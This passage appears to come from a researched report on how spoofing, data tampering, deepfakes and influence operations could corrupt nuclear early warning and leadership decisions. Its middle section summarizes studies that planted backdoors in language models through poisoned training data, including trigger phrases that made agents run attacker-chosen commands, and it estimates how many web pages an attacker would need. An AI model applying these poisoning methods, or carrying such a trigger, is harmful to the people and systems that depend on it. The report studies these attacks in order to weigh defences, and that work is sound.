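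An attacker who changes data after they leave the sensor does not have to imitate the heat or radio waves it detects. In 1979, a NORAD training tape accidentally introduced false data this way when a simulated attack entered the computer at the command centre. The satellites and radars had no matching observations, so comparing the computer's data with the records at the sensor sites could expose the mistake.

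Deliberate intrusions are harder to judge from public evidence. Johnson and Krabill argue that AI-enhanced cyberattacks on nuclear systems would be almost impossible to detect and authenticate, let alone attribute, in the time available for a launch decision. They say NORAD operators have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. But they also describe AI's effect on nuclear security as largely theoretical, and their scenarios are fictional.

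Their argument is strongest for attribution, because tracing an intruder through several networks will take longer than three minutes. The crew only needs to notice that the command centre's picture differs from what the sensor sites recorded, and it can do that without knowing who caused the difference. If the intruder has also changed the records at the sites, the comparison will fail.

An attacker might gain access to a system long before a crisis. Avin and Amadae describe how a state could try to supply components for a rival's military systems. It could also study the normal traffic on a network and make its own traffic match. A tool that detects only unusual traffic might then fail to flag it.

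### Data poisoning and the 250 documents

In data poisoning, the attack happens earlier, while engineers are training the model. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally unless the input contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment of this kind until then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

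One hundred documents were not enough for the attack, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would become impractical for a large model. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to hide them.

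The backdoor in this experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

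A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1 percent poison, then used only clean data to train them into agents that could run commands on a computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was ordinary text of a kind that the target's own computers might contain, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5 percent.

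That dose was 100 million tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), far more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. Tokens are the word fragments that models read. Hu and colleagues also tried a dose of about 500,000 tokens, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model. A small dose may therefore be enough to produce a harmful behaviour too, though less reliably.

Other experiments show that later training can deactivate a backdoor, depending on how it was planted. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from selected examples. Poisoning about 90 of the examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, or 2 percent of them, made the attack work more than 90 percent of the time. A further round of clean training on preferred answers then deactivated the backdoor.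 When the same type of training was applied to the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted earlier, its success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent.

Larger models can be less vulnerable to poisoned training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poisoned text to make models prefer one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only when a rare trigger appears, but nobody has compared the two in models of the sizes now in commercial use.

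### What poisoning means for closed military systems

The 250-document result does not mean that an outsider could easily poison a missile-warning model. All these experiments used language models, and the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting access to that data.

Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get text into a training set by posting comments on public websites. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the web pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of planted comments, and about 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to choose training text. Multiplying these rates gives a planted comment on a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250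 through. That is feasible with automation, but only works against a model that learns from the open web.

Because a classified archive of missile tracks is not on the open web, an adversary who wanted to poison it would need an insider, a contractor or a compromised supplier, or would have to stage real events for the satellites to record. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses "classic AI" to combine data for tactical early warning and is probably exploring machine learning. Classic AI follows programmed rules, so it has no training data to poison.

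Language models that summarize intelligence are more exposed to data poisoning. A military may run one on a closed network, but the model could already be poisoned if a company first trained it on web text. Isolation would stop some backdoors from doing harm, such as the one Hu and colleagues planted, which made the agent fetch a program from the internet. But a poisoned model could still write a misleading summary whenever a trigger appeared in a report. Participants at the Federation's workshop proposed isolating AI agents from other systems, but they still considered the risk of data poisoning high.

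Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender has this advantage only if it holds the training data. A defence ministry that buys a finished model may have no right to inspect that data, in which case it could only test the model's behaviour.

### What the defences can do

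Authentication is the most dependable defence against a forged message. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered civilian receivers this kind of authentication for navigation data since 2025. A valid code shows where a message came from and that nobody changed it on the way, but the content can still be false or misleading. A satellite that observes a decoy will sign genuine readings of it, and an intruder who controls the sensor can sign false data. An attacker may also be able to shift a receiver's calculated position without forging a code, by recording a genuine navigation signal and rebroadcasting it late.

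Consistency checks compare a report with something else that should agree with it. A reported missile track must be physically possible, and a ship reported at sea should not appear in port on a webcam. NORAD's comparison of outgoing messages with the original data is one such check. These checks work as long as the second source is independent. They can fail if the adversary has forged both sources to match, or if the comparison takes longer than the warning allows.

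Anomaly detectors search for unusual inputs, and some perform very well against an attack they were built to detect. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that existing defences could not stop. The researchers then built a detector for it that reached an F1-score of up to 99 percent, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Because they designed the detector specifically for their own attack, the score does not show how well it would detect others. Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts if forgeries were as rare as real nuclear attacks. Hu, Guo and colleagues also found that defences that try to restore the original image had difficulty removing infrared patches.

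Filtering and rewriting training data have had mixed results. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 percent of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments. The filters mostly removed low-quality pages in general and had little ability to detect poison. When another model rewrote the text before training, it removed strange strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. A false claim in normal prose looks like any other sentence, so a filter without the relevant facts has little basis for rejecting it.

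Certified robustness mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. One method adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote among the answers. If the winning margin is large enough, a small change to the input cannot overturn the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and could guarantee correct answers for 49 percent of images in a standard test, against changes no larger in total than shifting one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The guarantee would not apply to a large printed pattern, a decoy or an entirely invented missile track. Mishra and Reiner expect AI systems to become more robust against hostile inputs within four or five years, but a government cannot certify a warning system on the basis of that forecast.

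One-way data links use hardware that lets information travel from a sensor to a command centre but not back, which makes it much harder for an intruder in the command centre to reach the sensor. Full isolation from other networks goes further, and Avin and Amadae note that an attacker would then need physical access. A forged reading can still pass through a one-way link from the sensor to the command centre, and every software update creates another way in.

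Red-team exercises, in which trusted people play the attacker, can test all these defences together. They need to include real objects and equipment, since the pattern that worked best in Woo and Lee's simulation was not the best one in the field. Backdoors are especially hard for a red team to find. Hu and colleagues found almost no difference between poisoned and clean models on ordinary capability tests, where the largest scored 58.5 and 58.3 percent. Souly and colleagues showed that a backdoored model could also behave normally when it saw a phrase similar to the trigger, so testers who guess a phrase close to the trigger may still miss the backdoor. One team could plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and another could search for it, which would at least measure how often the searchers succeed.

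### Deceiving several sensors at once

People who trust the existing warning system may argue that forged sensor data matters little because deceiving several different sensors at once is close to infeasible. They are mostly right about attacks on the physical scene or the signal. An adversary would have to fake both the heat and the radar track without leaving other signs of the deception, and no experiment described here came close to that.

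But using different sensors does not guarantee that forged data will be detected. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier work in which researchers fooled infrared and visible-light detectors simultaneously, including with a board of small bulbs. Both detectors viewed the same object from nearby, so one physical change could affect both. A satellite and a ground radar are much harder to deceive with one object because they observe a missile from different places, mostly at different stages of its flight, and the radar sends out its own signal. Adding a second camera to a satellite would therefore provide less protection than adding a ground radar.

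The reply is much weaker once the data leave the sensors. If fusion software receives every feed, an attacker who controls its inputs or its model can make the sensors appear to agree on something none of them observed. The 1979 tape produced the same false agreement without an attacker. Fusion also changes how much one deceived sensor can affect the result, depending on how the software combines the reports.

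Suppose an infrared sensor and a radar each score the likelihood of a launch from 0 to 1, and the alarm threshold is 0.6. An attacker deceives the infrared sensor into giving 0.95, while the radar correctly gives 0.3. The alarm sounds if the software averages the scores, because the average is 0.625, but not if the software requires both scores to exceed 0.6. A learned model may combine the scores in a more complicated way, and its operators may not know which of these rules it resembles.

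If an alarm requires separate agreement, an adversary planning a real attack could prevent it by jamming or blinding one sensor, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A safer design would show the crew when sensors disagree, for example when the infrared sensor detects a launch but the radar does not, even though it should be able to by then. This is more useful than a single score of 0.625 because the crew can see which sensor to question.

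Fusion software can also help catch a forgery, since a program that receives every feed can find contradictions that nobody would notice across separate systems. Engineers could keep that benefit without creating a single point of failure by leaving the original infrared and radar displays on a path that bypasses the software. An attacker would then have to compromise the software and both displays to show the crew a consistent false picture.

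## Whether influence operations can reach a nuclear decision

Leaders interpret an unclear warning based on what they think the other side intends, and radar cannot show whether a claim about intentions is true. A false claim could reach a leader directly, through a phone call or social media. It could also reach the analysts and officers who brief the leader, or an AI tool that summarizes public material for them. False stories have reached ministers, and one such story provoked a public nuclear warning. No case is publicly known to have changed a state's nuclear readiness.

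### Direct to the leader

In December 2016 the website AWD News published a fabricated report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember Pakistan is a nuclear-armed state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. An account of the exchange by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, mentions no change in either country's nuclear forces.

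The forgers needed only text on an obscure website, not AI. Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, which made a quick private check harder. Asif made his mistake in public, so Israel could correct it in the same medium, but a leader who acted in secret on a false report would get no such correction.

In 2025 someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to get his counterparts to share information. Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, treats the case as a sign of how convincing voice cloning has become and asks what would happen if the target had access to nuclear controls. American officials, however, said the attempt had failed and was not very sophisticated. Getting a foreign minister to share information is also different from persuading one that an attack is coming.

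A forgery can seem more credible when it appears on a trusted channel. According to *States and disinformation* (Taran, 2026), hackers put a deepfake of President Zelensky on the website and live broadcast of the television channel Ukraine 24 on 16 March 2022. He appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, but they kept fighting. Sealed codes protect nuclear launch orders from this kind of forgery, but a president has no such protection when watching television or looking at a phone.

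President Trump and some of his close advisers have reshared deepfake videos several times, according to Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of Dumbacher's essay. This shows that fabricated material reaches him without first passing through an intelligence officer, though it does not prove that he believed the videos he shared.

### A false claim through official channels

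The best-documented case is Russia's "dirty bomb" campaign of October 2022. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. *Six Days in October*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records the campaign day by day.

On 23 October Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished such a bomb. The same day Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to discuss the claim. The United States, Britain and France quickly called it "transparently false". Russia's top general made similar calls on 24 October, and the head of its radiological defence forces said those forces were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On 26 October President Putin repeated the claim and oversaw Russia's annual nuclear exercise, which included launches of a land-based missile and a submarine missile. The next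 day he said that using nuclear weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. The explicit warnings ended abruptly on 28 October.

Bunn (2022) writes in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* that there was never any evidence for the "dirty bomb" claim. An International Atomic Energy Agency investigation also refuted it, according to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*.

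Western governments therefore detected the falsehood almost at once, without special software, but they did not know its purpose. President Biden said on 25 October that he could not tell whether Russia was preparing a false-flag attack, which it would carry out itself and blame on Ukraine. CSIS lists five possible purposes: preparing for nuclear use, coercing Ukraine and its supporters, acting on a sincere fear, frightening Russians into backing the war, and distracting attention from something else.

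Polina Sinovets (2026) favours a mixture of the first two explanations. Drollette (2026) reports in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that she argues Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible tactical nuclear strike in advance. In her view, he aimed to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro. CSIS considers coercion one of the weaker explanations, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movements of Russian nuclear forces. It finds that preparation for nuclear use and sincere fear each fit much of the evidence.

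These readings call for opposite responses. A show of force might deter a government that is bluffing or preparing a pretext, but it could convince a frightened one that an attack is coming. The United States avoided that risk by relying almost entirely on public statements and private diplomacy, and it encouraged India and China to publicly oppose nuclear use. Russia announced an order for its troops to leave the city of Kherson on 9 November and declared the withdrawal complete two days later.

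The October missile launches were part of a yearly exercise, so they are not evidence that the campaign raised Russia's readiness. Still, the United States and its allies urgently planned for a Russian nuclear strike, and *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* reports that William Burns, then director of the CIA, later spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical weapons in that period. It is hard to say how much the dirty-bomb story added to those fears, because Western leaders were also reacting to intercepted Russian military conversations about nuclear use.

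Russia revived the accusation in February 2026. The Arms Control Association notes that this time the claim did not seem to follow major battlefield setbacks and that Russia's most senior officials did not take it up. Such context, which a deepfake detector could not supply, helps an analyst judge what a false claim means.

### Through analysts and officers

India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan air base on 10 May 2025, during several days of fighting. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) reports that in the hours that followed, social media users shared fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with AI-made satellite images and videos of damaged airfields. Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* gives a similar account. Both are commentaries and describe the recording in similar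 terms, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

Much of the other false material was cruder. A study from the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad (CISS) describes false claims, misleading images and old battle footage that people passed off as current. Baig writes that claims about destroyed Pakistani cities and captured soldiers were quickly discredited. The fighting ended in a ceasefire, and there is no public evidence that the forged alert changed either side's nuclear readiness.

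A recording like that would still worry an intelligence service, because it watches rivals for nuclear alerts. The same is true of a 2023 deepfake that Dumbacher describes, in which Putin seemed to interrupt state television to announce full mobilization. Analysts could check either claim by looking for the troops, aircraft or launchers that a real order would move. That takes time, and India and Pakistan have little of it. CISS's *Generative AI and Deterrence Stability* argues that a conflict between them could reach nuclear use within minutes, because the two countries are close together and India keeps some missiles in canisters with their warheads attached.

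A large number of forgeries could do harm even if analysts rejected every one. Herbert Lin makes this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, noting that language models let people with little expertise produce false material in enormous volumes. In a passage in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he describes "plausible but false leads that analysts must treat as potentially meaningful". Suppose 20 analysts each need half an hour to trace a clip, so together they can clear 40 an hour. If 200 arrive, 160 are still waiting at the end of the hour, and a genuine warning may be among them.

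Nobody has a good count of how much false material there is. The Stimson Center's *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content* cites European Parliament researchers who estimated that people shared about 500,000 deepfake videos in 2023 and projected that they might share 8 million in 2025. Very few of those videos would have concerned military matters.

Forgers can also use AI to get close to officials. In September 2025, Lee reported in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that suspected North Korean hackers had made a fake military identity document to attack a South Korean target. The security firm Genians uncovered the operation, and RFA's *‘This is fake’* (2025) lists officials, journalists, human-rights activists and researchers among the group's targets. The hackers wanted access, but once inside a trusted person's account, they could also send a planted report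 from a genuine address, which the recipient would have less reason to doubt.

### Through a tool that reads the news

An AI tool that summarizes public sources could pass propaganda to an analyst who never visits the site that published it. Dumbacher notes that the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025. Shanahan fears that an AI summary could end up in a nuclear assessment, and such tools make that easier.

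The public evidence comes from commercial chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten of them on false stories from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33 percent of the time. In a separate NewsGuard report, which the Stimson Center cites, leading chatbots spread false information in 35 percent of tests on a broader set of topics.

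In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates than NewsGuard did. The four chatbots they tested repeated Kremlin-linked false claims in 5 percent of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8 percent. Some of the difference probably comes from NewsGuard's prompts, which included leading questions and requests that a malicious user might make. An analyst asking neutral questions would probably see fewer false claims.

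Even the lower rate could matter to a busy office. If the office asked 20 separate questions about planted stories and each answer had a 5 percent chance of repeating one, the chance of at least one false answer would be about 64 percent. The real figure should be lower because most questions do not concern planted stories.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the problem arises mainly where reliable sources have written little about a subject, and they will have written nothing about a nuclear crisis in its first hour. An adversary could prepare false pages for that hour, and a tool that searches the web would find them before any correction. This differs from poisoning the training data, because the model itself could be sound and still retrieve a false page.

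A summary tool could reduce the danger if it showed the original source of each claim and grouped copies of the same story. If ten websites repeat one fabricated report, the tool should count them as one source, because counting them separately would make the propaganda look better supported than it is.

### Lin's three crises

Lin considers how AI could contribute to nuclear escalation in three hypothetical settings, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists as a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. According to Drollette, the scenarios show AI shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear states use to show their intentions. The governments in these settings differ in how well they could check a false report, so the stage at which a forgery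 would most likely be stopped before it affected a nuclear decision also differs.

In a crisis over Taiwan, the hardest step for an influence operation would be turning a false belief into nuclear use. American and Chinese forces would be watching the strait with their own ships, aircraft and satellites. If a forged video showed a warship sinking, its navy could check by calling the ship. A forgery might more plausibly start or widen a conventional fight before anyone checked. The nuclear danger would then come from real attacks, especially on satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

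North Korea has far fewer satellites and sensors than the United States to check a report, and its leaders have reason to fear losing their small nuclear force in a first strike. If they believed a forgery, they might act on it quickly. But a forger would have difficulty getting it to them, because North Korea cuts most of its people off from the internet and few outsiders have any contact with its leadership. A fake can easily reach an American president, but missile-warning sensors would show whether North Korea had launched anything, and enough American forces would survive a first strike that the president could wait.

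The doubtful step in the European case is Russia mistaking a NATO exercise for an attack. NATO announces its large exercises in advance, and Russia can look for the preparations that a real attack would require. In October 2022, a false dirty-bomb claim coincided with a genuine Russian nuclear exercise, and the United States neither mistook the exercise for an attack nor responded with an alert. The comparison is only partial, because the United States was the observer then. If Russian leaders sincerely believed the dirty-bomb claim, which CSIS considers possible, they might also misread a NATO exercise.

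Drollette presents October 2022 as a reason to take such scenarios seriously. The events of that month support the claim that disinformation can cause alarm at the highest level, but governments also recognized the lie quickly and responded with restraint.

### A third party that wants a war

Many analysts worry that a third party could start a war that neither nuclear state wants and escape its effects. Strategists call this catalytic war. During the Cold War, they mostly feared that a small nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a major nuclear exchange, which never happened. The Modern War Institute argues that AI and social media make catalytic war more plausible, since even a group unable to build a nuclear weapon might be able to forge evidence that seems to justify using one.

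It gives three fictional examples. In the first, a group deceives two rivals at once, so that each thinks the other is attacking, and one strikes first. In the second, an actor floods public platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show a state moving its mobile nuclear launchers. In the third, a government hires hackers to leak a deepfake of foreign commanders planning a strike, and the video enters the target's AI-assisted intelligence system.

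In the second example, a lot has to go wrong before the forged images lead to an attack. The threatened state attacks under pressure from its military, even though it cannot verify the images. A state with its own reconnaissance satellites could look for the launchers. A state without satellites could ask an ally or commercial operators to look, or telephone the government that supposedly moved the launchers. The Modern War Institute itself suggests that the crisis might end peacefully if software traces the forgery in time or the accused state gives a private assurance.

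Private assurances depend on trust, and officials can lie in their calls, as Shoigu did. An accused state would do better to offer evidence the other side could check, such as by letting a satellite photograph launchers in their garages. States could do this faster if they had agreed beforehand what to show each other, instead of having to negotiate it while a false video spreads.

The AWD News story resembles a third-party provocation because it set a Pakistani minister against Israel without either government planning it. Whoever wrote it may only have wanted readers, but a hostile state or group could copy the method at very little cost and try many times. The low odds of any one attempt succeeding are therefore only partly reassuring.

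### What detectors and provenance records can do

Deepfake detectors do much worse on material from the internet than on older research collections. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The paper reports each detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

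Freely available detectors that had scored an AUC close to 1 on earlier tests lost 50 percent of it on video, 48 percent on audio and 45 percent on images. Many did little better than guessing. Commercial products did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts.

Later work has closed some of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned a simple image detector and reached 81 percent accuracy on the same benchmark, against 82 percent for the best commercial product in the original tests. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 percent on that benchmark, and that in another test, lowering the quality of a file defeats most open-source detectors. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one model's AUC fell from about 99 percent on controlled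 material to 80 to 81 percent on a more realistic collection. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that commercial detectors have been markedly less accurate on real material than their vendors' marketing claims.

A detector that is 82 percent accurate would be of limited use in a crisis. Suppose officers receive 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake, and the detector is right about 82 percent of the fake clips and 82 percent of the genuine ones. It catches 41 fakes and misses 9. It also flags 171 genuine clips, so only about one in five flagged clips is fake. At 99 percent accuracy, more than four in five flagged clips would be fake. At 82 percent, the detector could help officers decide which clips to examine first, but its verdict alone would be weak grounds for dismissing a clip.

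The benchmark may understate how well detectors work in daily use, because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues also removed images and videos without realistic human faces, so their results do not show how well software would recognize forgeries that matter for nuclear warning, such as a fake satellite photograph of an airfield. The commercial products date from December 2024, and both forgeries and detectors have changed since.

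The human analysts in the study looked for visual flaws, searched for the original recording, compared it with the suspicious copy and read professional fact-checks. Two trained people still disagreed on 6.6 percent of videos, 7.9 percent of audio items and 9 percent of images, mostly over whether an item could be classified at all. The analysts' method suits a warning centre better than relying on a detector's score, but it works poorly for a new recording with no known original.

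Provenance standards help people verify genuine files. Under the best-known standard, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. Altering the file afterward invalidates the signature. Governments could sign their leaders' speeches this way so that rivals could verify them within seconds. But a missing record proves little, because most genuine files have none and many websites remove the records. A leaked or intercepted recording, which might cause the most alarm in a crisis, would almost never have one.

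China took a related approach in September 2025, when it began requiring labels on AI-generated content online. Baig mentions the rule but thinks the problem is too big for one country. Labels help with honest or careless users, but a foreign intelligence service trying to deceive a rival would leave them off.

### Who watches for foreign campaigns

Some governments have offices that follow foreign influence campaigns full time. France created Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference using public sources. In 2024 Viginum exposed the group of websites that researchers call the Pravda network, a year before NewsGuard tested chatbots on the network's claims. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which began work in 2022, identifies foreign influence campaigns and trains officials and the public to resist them.

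Neither office is part of a nuclear warning system, and Sweden has no nuclear weapons. They would help in a nuclear crisis through work done beforehand. Analysts who already know which websites and accounts belong to a foreign campaign can recognize its next story much faster than if they had to examine each video from scratch. The European Union's diplomatic service does similar monitoring. Kohanets reports in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* that the service counted 540 cases of foreign manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 channels and websites. The count measures activity, not how many people believed the material.

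The United States, by contrast, moved in 2025 to close or shrink its offices for countering foreign influence. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, about two months before the impostor began using his voice. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its functions into other offices. Critics had accused these bodies of encouraging censorship of Americans. An office serving only warning officers and diplomats could partly avoid that concern. American intelligence agencies can study foreign propaganda without a dedicated centre, but someone then has to make sure their findings reach the people on a threat conference.

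### How much disinformation moves leaders

There are good reasons to doubt that an influence operation could cause a nuclear war. Nuclear-armed governments have secret intelligence, diplomats and, in the largest states, their own satellites. Officials rejected the dirty-bomb claim within a day. CISS thinks tweets alone are unlikely to start a crisis between India and Pakistan, although messages forged in officials' names could make an existing one worse.

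Research on ordinary citizens also often finds small effects. A campaign can persuade few people if most of those it reaches already agree with it. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared American Twitter users' exposure to a Russian influence campaign in 2016 with their attitudes and votes. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

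Newer AI systems may be more persuasive than those posts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI outperformed champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such a system can answer a particular person's objections, unlike a mass-produced tweet.

Neither study tested a president or a general during a missile warning. Eady and colleagues measured the effect of a broad campaign on voters, whereas a nuclear influence operation might need to convince only one adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in direct exchanges. A foreign agent would struggle to arrange such an exchange with a senior official and could hardly conduct it in the ten minutes before a launch decision. A slow campaign aimed at advisers or analysts, months before any crisis, is more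 plausible. It would only need to convince them that the rival government was willing to fire missiles, not that it had already done so.

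## Whether human operators catch a machine's errors

Lin warns that a leader may have only the information that software provides. This warning applies to any false information, whether it comes from faulty software, a forger or a mistaken analyst.

If a real attack and a forged one produce the same high-confidence report of incoming missiles, any rule the president follows will lead him to the same decision in both cases, either to launch or to hold back. A person making the final decision can therefore add valuable caution, but cannot tell the forgery from the attack without information from another source. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning to be false in 1983, did not rely on the computer's output alone.

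Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and crews had learned from established practice to default to the automated settings.

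### Experiments on automation bias

That account of the Patriot accidents comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from an AI. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

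People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI (their knowledge, experience and familiarity) increased. Those with the least background changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more, and only deeper training would make them rely on it less.

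The percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. The top of the range also includes few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a later study that separated good advice from bad, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For automation bias, they looked only at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

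After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all American and mostly male, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They also did better in practice, getting 77 percent of answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The statistical adjustment accounts for sex and practice scores, but not for every other difference between people who choose a military academy and those who don't.

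Even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. If three officers had that error rate and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept a wrong recommendation only about once in 1,750 times. But officers who look at the same screen and hear one another on a conference call are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

The experiment was easier than nuclear warning in one respect, because participants had the aircraft in front of them and could check it themselves. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which may have made them unusually alert. A warning system worth buying should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

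Operators' trust in a tool affects accidents and deliberate deception differently. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool gets 10 alerts in 1,000 wrong and its wary crew catches 80 percent of the errors, so an average of two get through. A more accurate tool gets only one alert in 1,000 wrong, but its trusting crew catches just 40 percent of the errors, so an average of 0.6 get through. The more accurate tool is still safer against accidents. But an adversary whose forgery fools both tools would get past the wary crew 20 percent of the time and the trusting crew 60 percent of the time. A record of high accuracy in peacetime could therefore make an attack by deception more likely to succeed.

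### When people ignore a correct machine

The opposite failure, called algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours accepting it. In the West Point study, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept wrong advice, but they did not seem better at accepting correct advice.

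These figures may greatly overstate distrust, however. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are very close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice, about 520 for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of those who "rejected" correct advice were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

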